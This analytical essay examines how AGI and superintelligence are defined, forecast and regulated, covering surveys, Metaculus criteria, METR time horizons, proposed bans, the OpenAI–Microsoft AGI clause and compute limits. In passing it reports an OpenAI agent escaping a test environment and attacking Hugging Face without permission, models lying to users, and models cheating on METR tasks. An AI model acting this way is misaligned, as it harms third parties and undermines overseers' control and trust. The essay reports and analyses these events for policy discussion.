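A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains or loses from the result, who certifies that a system has met it, who can check or appeal that decision, and who may change the rule. It produces a description instead of a rating. A company that profits from announcing AGI may still have written a good definition, but people should know about the profit before they let the company decide when the definition applies.

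Aguilera Briones stresses that definitions are not hypotheses and that "no result refutes them". Results show only whether a system meets a definition, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not show that Bostrom's definition is wrong, and AI's poor taste in research proposals cannot refute Smith's looser one. A critic of either definition has to show that it is unclear or serves its purpose badly.

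Aguilera Briones is concerned with reaching public verdicts. Other purposes would call for other priorities. A rule for triggering safety measures, for example, should trigger them early, even if that means some false alarms, which would be a serious fault in a rule for awarding a prize.

The stability criterion forbids changing a threshold after the results are known. This would stop people from raising the threshold whenever a machine passes it, or lowering it to fit a product. A result sometimes reveals that a test was poor, as Deep Blue's victory did for chess, and people may then adopt a better test for later systems. But they have to keep a record of the old test and admit that the machine passed it.

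Aguilera Briones rates five kinds of definition, each through one example, and adds the view that no shared definition is possible or desirable:

| What the definition measures | Example | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on most cognitive tasks | A composite of popular claims | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
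| Position on a scale of levels | *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| A profile of mental abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency at learning new tasks | François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Nothing, because values differ | *Unsocial Intelligence* | Low | – | – | – | – |

No definition rates high on stability. The designers of Chollet's puzzles announced and explained why the second version was much harder than the first, but the puzzles still lose marks because nobody can directly compare scores on the two. Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence would probably rate high for its standard, since it specifies the number of experts, their time and their technology. It could hardly rate high for its test, because it doesn't list the domains it means by "virtually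 all domains."

Aguilera Briones then applies the definitions to a common argument, that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the performance definition could support this conclusion. *Levels of AGI* placed the systems at its lowest level, the two definitions with the best ratings did not count them as AGI, and the economic definition was inconclusive without evidence about jobs. These results are too old to describe today's AI, but they show that the same systems can pass under one definition and fail under another.

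Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the ratings. Nobody has tested whether other people would give the same ratings, as Aguilera Briones acknowledges, so the questions are probably more useful than the ratings.

### Should people drop the threshold?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather stop looking for a threshold. In May 2025 they published *AGI is not a milestone* in AI Snake Oil. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises it as arguing that AGI is not "a clear or actionable threshold". Most of their reasons apply to superintelligence too.

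In "AGI Is Not a Milestone," Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because nobody could mistake the explosion and it changed the world at once. AGI, they argue, will be neither unmistakable nor immediate in its effects. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some commentators called it AGI and others saw only a marginal improvement, so people evidently do not know AGI when they see it.

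Narayanan and Kapoor find a fault in each way of defining it:

- A definition based on effects, such as outperforming people at most valuable work, describes the state of the world and not the machine. Whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it experiment on patients.
- A definition based on what happens inside the machine, such as whether it truly understands, is very hard to test.
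- A definition based on test scores encourages developers to build systems that do well on the tests without being useful elsewhere.

An announcement of AGI would not help anyone decide what to do either. New technologies take decades to spread, because companies have to develop products, retrain workers and reorganise. They argue that the risks also do not suddenly change, because capability is different from power. A system's power depends on what people allow it to do, and people can keep withholding power however capable the system becomes.

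The argument about the economy has held up well so far, since American productivity growth is still unremarkable eighteen months later. The argument about power has held up less well. In July, OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face without permission. OpenAI could still shut the agent down, but a sufficiently capable system can evidently gain some power without being given it.

A defender of thresholds can also answer that a line can be useful even if it doesn't mark a sudden change in nature. People mature gradually, but courts need a fixed age, such as eighteen, to decide whom to treat as an adult. Aguilera Briones observes that regulations and contracts can depend on a yes-or-no verdict about AGI. Those bound by such a rule can act on a declaration that AGI has arrived because people have agreed to do so.

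This shows that people need thresholds, but not that they need one called AGI or superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. They concede that it might be possible and might cause abrupt changes, and point out that a system could reach AGI without recursive self-improvement, or improve itself recursively without reaching AGI. A warning system needs a level that triggers it, so they want a threshold too, though a narrower one.

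The best reply to them is therefore to keep thresholds but use different ones for different purposes. A safety regulator could track how much AI research is done without people, or whether a model can break into protected networks. An employment ministry could count the occupations in which employers prefer machines to people. These thresholds would be imprecise too, but testers could look for the relevant evidence without first agreeing on what superintelligence is.

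## How much do forecasts depend on the definition?

Changing the definition can move a forecast by decades, even if the forecaster's view of AI progress stays the same. But definitions explain only part of the disagreement about dates. People who answer the same question can give dates many years apart, and a single group may give very different dates for practically the same event.

### An invented example

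Suppose a forecaster has listed every intellectual task and believes that the share on which AI outperforms people follows an S-shaped logistic curve. The numbers here are invented:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 2026)/2))

Solving for t gives the date at which AI's share reaches any chosen threshold p:

t = 2026 + 2 ln(p / (1 − p))

A second forecaster agrees that AI leads on half the tasks in 2026 but expects progress after that to take twice as long, so the 2 in both formulas becomes a 4.

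| Share of tasks required | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2026 | 2026 |
| 90% | 2030 | 2035 |
| 99% | 2035 | 2044 |
| 99.9% | 2040 | 2054 |
| 100% | Never | Never |

The first forecaster could reach three different conclusions from the same belief, depending on the definition. Superintelligence is already here if it means leading on half of all tasks, coming soon if it means 90 per cent, and always ahead if it means every task. A strict definition also makes a forecast more sensitive to the assumed pace of progress. The two forecasters agree about the lowest threshold but are fourteen years apart on 99.9 per cent.

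The answer "never" arises partly because the curve is smooth, while a real list of tasks is finite. The first forecaster would expect people to lead on fewer than one task from about 2040 if the list had 1,000 tasks, and from about 2054 if it had a million. The date for "every task" therefore depends on how finely the list divides up the work.

For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected data for something like a real version of this curve. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of how well AI did more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend lasts, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88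 to 97 per cent on most text-based tasks by 2030.

A logistic curve drawn through 60 and 70 per cent reaches about 93 per cent in mid-2030, 99 per cent in 2036 and 99.9 per cent in about 2043. Two rounded figures are far too little evidence for the later dates, but the curve shows how long the last few per cent could take. The workers also judged whether the results were of "minimally sufficient quality". A machine could score 100 per cent by that standard and still be worse than a good employee at every task.

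### Every task or every occupation?

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance:

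| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 the two dates were 69 years apart. This is odd, because jobs consist largely of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, attributes the later date to the need for economic deployment. But Grace and her colleagues had told respondents in both groups to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

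Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. They note that people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. That may well have reminded them of obstacles that are easy to overlook when the question is about "every task". If so, the survey differs from the invented example, where one consistent belief gave different dates for different thresholds. The surveyed researchers gave different dates for almost the same threshold, which suggests that many had no settled belief about when it would be reached.

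Even the form of the question changed the forecasts. Respondents asked to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

Beating people at every task is already a dominance definition, but respondents distinguished it from being far ahead. They gave a median 10 per cent chance that AI would be "vastly better" than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty. Someone who requires a large margin could therefore infer from the same survey that superintelligence will probably arrive well after 2047.

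The 2023 results are now dated. Respondents expected AI to take much longer to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics than to do most of the other tasks, and OpenAI's agents solved one less than three years later. In July 2025, Grace replied to a question in AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results of a 2024 round "should be out soon", but the AI Impacts blog still listed no results from it in January 2026.

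A smaller survey with the same wording gave much earlier dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of the participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90 per cent by 2040. They had chosen to take part in a survey about AI's near future, and most had some experience in the field, usually five years or less. Their median was 17 years earlier than that of the 2023 researchers, and the wording cannot explain the gap. Much of it is probably due to who took part and to the progress AI had made in between.

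People can also disagree about what a shared definition covers. Epoch AI thought "every task" seemed to include robotics, whereas AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the same survey as asking about "every cognitive task". A respondent who expected good robots to take another ten years could have given either of two dates, depending on whether they counted robotics.

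Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions cause some but not all of the disagreement, since people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. The targets are easily mixed, even in their own report, where they define AGI mainly as doing "most economically valuable work" at or above human level but cite a survey date for AI doing every task. In the invented example, AI can do most tasks in 2026 but never becomes able to do every task.

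### What would settle the question?

A forecasting platform eventually has to decide who was right, so it replaces words like "general" with resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question. Three users wrote the most often cited questions on Metaculus, one of the largest such platforms. Anthony (2020) set the lowest bar in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and Barnett (2020) set a higher one in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. casens (2021) asked in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* how long superintelligence would take to follow weak AGI.

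| Threshold | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award; work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to; do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics exam; learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play |
| General AI | Pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to unmask it; assemble a complicated model car from instructions; average 90 per cent on a broad set of exam questions; solve programming problems |
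| Superintelligent AI | Do any task people could do in 2021 as well as the best of them, or acquire the ability within seven days |

The superintelligence rule uses a human baseline from 2021, much as Google DeepMind's definition uses one from 2010. It covers professional sport and cooking as well as science, and a system may qualify by designing robots to do these things. It is therefore much stricter about scope than Bostrom's definition, which concerns the intellect, but more lenient about the margin, because a system only has to equal the best human.

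These are the median forecasts at various times:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Months from weakly general AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – | – |
| Around the start of 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 | 42 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 33 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | – |
| About June 2026 | June 2028 | – | – |
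| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 28 |

According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), the first date in the table was about 25 years earlier than the one forecasters had given in early 2020. The date for weakly general AI then moved 29 months later in the 35 months to June 2026, so it stayed two to two and a half years away. Soon afterwards it moved nearly ten months earlier.

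The forecast date for general AI moved more than three years later during 2025, then most of the way back. It is now only seven months later than it was in early 2025 and falls just inside Vinge's window. Both thresholds are therefore nearer than they were, but someone who followed only the weaker one between 2023 and mid-2026 could reasonably have called it always just ahead.

If the two delays are independent, the median date for superintelligence is more than a year later than January 2030, the date given by adding 28 months to September 2027. January 2030 would also put superintelligence ten months before general AI, although a machine that could do every human task could certainly assemble a model car. Medians do not usually add up to the median of the sum, and here both forecasts have a long tail of late dates, which makes the combined median later.

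Neither AGI question had been settled at the time of the latest of these forecasts, and people disagree about how close the weaker one is to being met. Blockchain News reports that Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that models had met every condition except the Atari game. But the report credits several models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the rules require a single system to meet every condition. Metaculus's administrators have also read the Loebner condition as requiring well-informed judges who ask questions designed to expose the machine, so GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations may not count.

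Another condition, that the system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, has become harder to meet as AI has improved. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly exceeded that limit. Under a strict reading, a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would still fail the school mathematics requirement if its training data included ten or more of these exams.

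Precise rules can also miss what people care about. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small prediction market, gave a 76 per cent chance that its creator would not feel comfortable using the term AGI for the first system to meet Metaculus's criteria. The creator worried that a rigid model that could not develop truly new abilities might satisfy every rule. Conversely, a machine that was brilliant at science but could not control a robot arm would fail.

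### A ladder of milestones

*AI 2027* does not depend on a single threshold. The scenario passes through several stages between AI that programs better than people and superintelligence, and the AI Futures Project now gives separate forecasts for three:

1. **Automated Coder:** AI that a leading AI company values more than its human programmers.
2. **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** the group's demanding version of AGI, which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
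3. **Artificial superintelligence:** the final milestone, beyond the level of top experts.

A system that equalled the best experts at every task and could also build capable robots might count as AGI under the AI Futures Project's definition and as superintelligence under Metaculus's. Anyone who quoted both "AGI" forecasts in a headline would be comparing very different machines.

Separate milestones make it easier to see where forecasters disagree. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected the Automated Coder sooner than Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, but Top-Expert-Dominating AI later. Which of the two seems to expect faster progress therefore depends on whether the question is about programming or AGI. The commenter may expect the judgment needed outside programming to be harder to automate.

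In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated the date of the first milestone in three ways, by extrapolating the leading company's revenue, the length of task that AI can complete, and how much AI speeds up programmers. The three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is some evidence for the dates, and Daniel Kokotajlo found it somewhat reassuring, but he and his colleagues chose the inputs for all three methods and admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

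His colleague Brendan considered the model's forecasts too confident. The model gave about a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. He lowered these to 60 and 80 per cent. The group also added the time needed to train each new AI model, which makes a very fast move from the first milestone to the later ones less likely.

The update also specifies that the dates are based on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this, and some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite of what the group's documents implied. If governments slow AI down, the milestones could arrive years late without showing that the group was wrong about the technology.

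Forecasts can be imprecise even when the milestone is clearly defined. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2195. That range, from one person using one definition, is more than twice as wide as the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations in the researcher survey.

### Effects instead of abilities

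Some forecasters prefer to ask when AI will change the world rather than when it will reach a certain ability. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters who use this definition don't have to decide which tasks count or which people a machine must beat, and their forecasts address the consequences that governments have to prepare for.

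*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a definition of transformative AI that anyone could check. A forecasting tournament on threats to humanity defined it as a year in which the world's real economic output exceeds 115 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year. At that rate, the economy would double in five years. An ordinary recovery from a recession would not count, because output is compared with its previous peak. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, gave a median chance of 3.8 per cent that this would happen by 2070.

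Forecasts still depend on wording when the definition is based on effects. The experts in the same tournament gave transformative AI a 16 per cent chance by 2070. They gave world economic growth of more than 15 per cent only a 10 per cent chance by 2100, although this is nearly the same event with thirty more years to happen. The mention of AI may have made them think of different reasons for growth.

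The main weakness of defining superintelligence by its economic effects is that those effects can lag far behind ability. Regulation, slow construction or a war could hold back growth for years after a superintelligence existed. AI could also transform the world for the worse without raising output at all.

Forecasters who expect AGI soon do not necessarily expect such growth. On Metaculus, 35 people gave a median forecast of 7.4 per cent for world economic growth five years after AGI. That would be extraordinary by recent standards, but it is only half of what the tournament's definition of transformative AI requires. If growth matched their forecast, they could say that AGI had arrived but transformative AI had not.

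### The length of a task

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled people do the tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
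3. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's chance of success, which tends to fall as tasks get longer.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50 per cent is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon.

An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours. The agent itself is usually several times faster than a person. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

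Time horizons appeal to forecasters because the unit is familiar and the trend has been regular. *METR Time Horizons* compares its original estimate of a doubling every seven months with a recent pace of one every 3.5 months, which multiplies the horizon by about ten each year. Getting from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings, or about four years at the older pace and two at the newer one.

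But METR's tasks are unusually well defined, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge built up over months. METR finds that agents do worse on messier tasks, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A single number for coding therefore doesn't show the uneven abilities that make today's AI so hard to classify.

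The test is also nearly too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that the test had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's 95 per cent interval for that model's horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted in Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR now regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

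At this level, the scoring rules can matter more than the model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The treatment of cheating made a far bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon as about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

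Even with perfect measurements of time horizons, forecasters would not know which length amounts to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project now relies less on time horizons, partly because it does not know what length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. A system that was as reliable as human experts at tasks of every length would arguably have an infinite horizon, and only hyperbolic growth would reach one. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, but forecasters still disagree strongly about whether the trend will steepen.

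## How do laws, treaties and contracts handle the threshold?

People who write rules about superintelligence usually define it in words and then limit something easier to check, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. They do this because a ban on building superintelligence has to apply before it exists, when nobody can test whether it meets the definition. But these limits cover some systems that few people would call superintelligent and miss others that may be more dangerous.

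### Defining something that nobody has built

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, used its *Statement on Superintelligence* to call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could develop it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its preamble describes a superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates.

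No AI system in 2026 meets this definition, which requires AI to be far better than the best people at nearly everything. Today's models are still worse than experts at judging research proposals. The conditions for ending the prohibition are much vaguer. One of them, strong public support, might mean 51 per cent in an opinion poll or 80 per cent in a referendum, and a court would have to decide what counts, even though a petition can leave it open.

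Developers would also find such a prohibition hard to obey, because they don't know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. A company that trained a slightly better model every few months could honestly expect each one to fall short of the definition and still end up building one that the law forbids.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could kill everyone. Their introduction describes superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", but the treaty defines it by its ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

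The treaty's definition is based on danger instead of intelligence. A machine that was brilliant at designing viruses but mediocre at everything else might meet it, though it would not meet Bostrom's. Nobody has shown that any 2026 system could destroy humanity, and nobody could safely test this. Scher and colleagues' treaty would therefore limit the computation used in training, track AI chips and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, instead of enforcing the definition directly.

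### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by September 2026 both the United States and the United Kingdom had bills to ban superintelligent AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who wrote the American bill, tightened their definition within three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill they introduced on 23 September covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

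Today's best models would probably have met the first definition, since mathematics, programming and translation alone make up a fairly broad range. Whether they meet the second depends on the human baseline. A model may well beat a typical adult in most cognitive domains, but it would not beat the leading specialist in each.

This ambiguity matters more in the bill than in research because some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and the phrase "human cognitive performance" offers little guidance.

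The bill does not rely on that definition alone. It also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. This is a sensible way to make a ban apply early enough, but it depends on a good choice of characteristics. The bill lists six, and a single one is enough to make a system illegal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe five of them between them:

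| Precursor | Does AI in 2026 have it? |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Probably. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | Yes. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Disputed, and hard to test safely |
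| Deceiving humans | Yes. Models sometimes lie to their users |
| Modifying its own functions | Only indirectly. A model does not change after training, but it can help to train its successor |

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would therefore criminalise current AI for what future AI might do. Its best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said when they announced the bill that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Barrett (2026), in *AI is now building its own successor*, reported similar disclosures from two leading AI companies that month. Lawyers could argue about whether doubling the pace of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but the bill covers a system that automates research regardless of how large the effect is.

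Casar came closest to answering Reason's objection two months before its article appeared, when he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". His remarks are compatible with the objection, because the bill could leave a small system that reads X-rays legal while making every leading language model illegal.

A better defence is that the sponsors want to restrict today's leading models. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders argues in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that companies are already losing control of their technology. It also wants the new federal agency to supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities", so a company might be able to keep a model by removing the banned capability. That could be difficult, because a model that finds security flaws for engineers to repair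 can usually find them for an attacker too.

If the sponsors intend this, "superintelligence" is a misleading name for what they would ban. Reason also points out that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A developer could face prison for ignoring the risk that a model would deceive people, even if nobody thought the model was close to superintelligent.

Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, which he hopes could attract Republican support. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the original bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The original bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it, so Casar would need new wording.

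Other American bills attach milder consequences to their definitions. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, for example, would require developers to have advanced systems tested. According to Congress Docket, which summarises legislation, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. Under the bill, a system must also be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Today's models are much less likely to meet this definition than the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, because a system must have all of these features rather than a single precursor.

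A defence bill from the same year defines AGI even more loosely, as AI with the "potential" to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to BillTrack50. Almost any promising research program might have that potential. The loose wording does little harm because the bill only sets up a committee, whose duties end in 2027.

How long a rule lasts also affects how good its definition needs to be. Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and is open to a pause of several years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) he opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. A rough definition may be good enough for a three-year pause, but a permanent ban would need one that still makes sense for machines nobody has yet imagined.

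### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The best-known attempt to apply such a threshold was in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the companies agreed that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would not extend to AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

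This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had also privately agreed on a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could earn its early investors the maximum profit they were entitled to, about $100 billion.

A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it measures commercial success rather than ability. A company could earn $100 billion from a product that only wrote advertisements, while a superintelligence might earn far less if competitors had one too and drove the price down. Even the profit test left room for argument, because somebody had to judge what a system was "capable" of earning before it had earned it.

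In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. They also made less depend on the panel's decision. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. It would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel confirmed AGI, and would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first.

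The panel addressed the conflict of interest but not the definition. Experts could have agreed on every test result and still disagreed about what counts as "most" valuable work. On the evidence available in 2026, they would have had trouble finding that OpenAI had met its charter's definition, because people still do most paid work, and much of it involves physical tasks or months of accumulated context.

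In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stopped making payments depend on a judgment about what OpenAI's technology had achieved. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Accountants can check both limits without deciding what intelligence is. The companies could replace the threshold because they mainly care about who gets paid, but a government that wants to prevent a particular kind of machine cannot replace its threshold with a date.

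### Limits on computation

Lawmakers most often use training computation as a substitute. It is the total number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs while training a model, and a developer can estimate it before starting. A common approximation for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and D is the number of pieces of text it trains on (tokens, roughly word fragments). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

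Whether that model is legal depends on the rule:

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, lower limit | 10²² | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| Draft treaty, upper limit | 10²⁴ | Training is illegal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ | Work pauses until a new department sets rules |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes a "systemic risk" and adds duties |
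| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10²⁶ | The system counts as "advanced" and needs testing |

The treaty would forbid the example model, which would fall just under the 10²⁵ thresholds in the Sanders–Casar bill and the EU AI Act, and far below the 10²⁶ threshold in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider it far worse to set the limit too high than too low. They acknowledge that some existing models are above it. They put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

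Inspectors can enforce limits like these because large training runs need thousands of expensive chips. The treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone could still break the rules with an unmonitored cluster of that size, but if each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, it would take about a week to reach the treaty's lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

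The main weakness is that computation is a poor measure of ability, and it gets worse over time. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in two years and 10²⁴ in four. A fixed limit would then permit abilities that it was meant to prevent. Officials could correct for this by lowering the limit, but they would need to publish their method in advance to avoid the suspicion that they were moving the threshold to suit the result.

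Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A rule with that threshold would have missed some of the most capable systems in the world. The lower threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill may have covered them, but Kaplan's figure does not show how many were above 10²⁵.

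He added that public estimates of Claude's training computation had usually been too high. Regulators who relied on outside estimates could therefore misjudge which models were above the limit, and they would need access to the companies' records or chips.

Limits on training also don't cover the computation people use afterwards. None of the work that OpenAI's 10,000 agents did on the Navier–Stokes problem would count towards the model's training total. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so limiting a company's total computation may work better than limiting each training run.

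### Capability triggers and waiting periods

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly use capability triggers, which require safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. Sanders's office quotes several of the companies' related promises. Meta promised to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate without adequate safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the models outpaced its safety measures.

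Some triggers are fairly precise. OpenAI's April 2025 framework treated self-improvement as critical if AI could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. The baseline stays at 2024 even as progress speeds up. The roughly twofold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic would fall well short of this trigger, although METR used a slightly later baseline and a different measure. The same acceleration might already be illegal under the Sanders–Casar bill.

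A capability trigger follows the danger more closely than a limit on computation does, but it works only after somebody has trained the model and tested it properly. The company usually does both, and it also decides whether its safeguards are good enough, even though it loses money if it decides they are not.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed moving some of these decisions to government in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

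The wait would slow the feedback that I. J. Good described. Suppose the first new generation of models takes 180 days to build, and each generation builds its successor in half the time. The build times would be 180, 90, 45 days and so on, so infinitely many generations would fit into 360 days. With a wait of 75 days after each generation, there could never be more than about five in a year. The rule would have little effect while progress was slow and the most effect if progress accelerated sharply.

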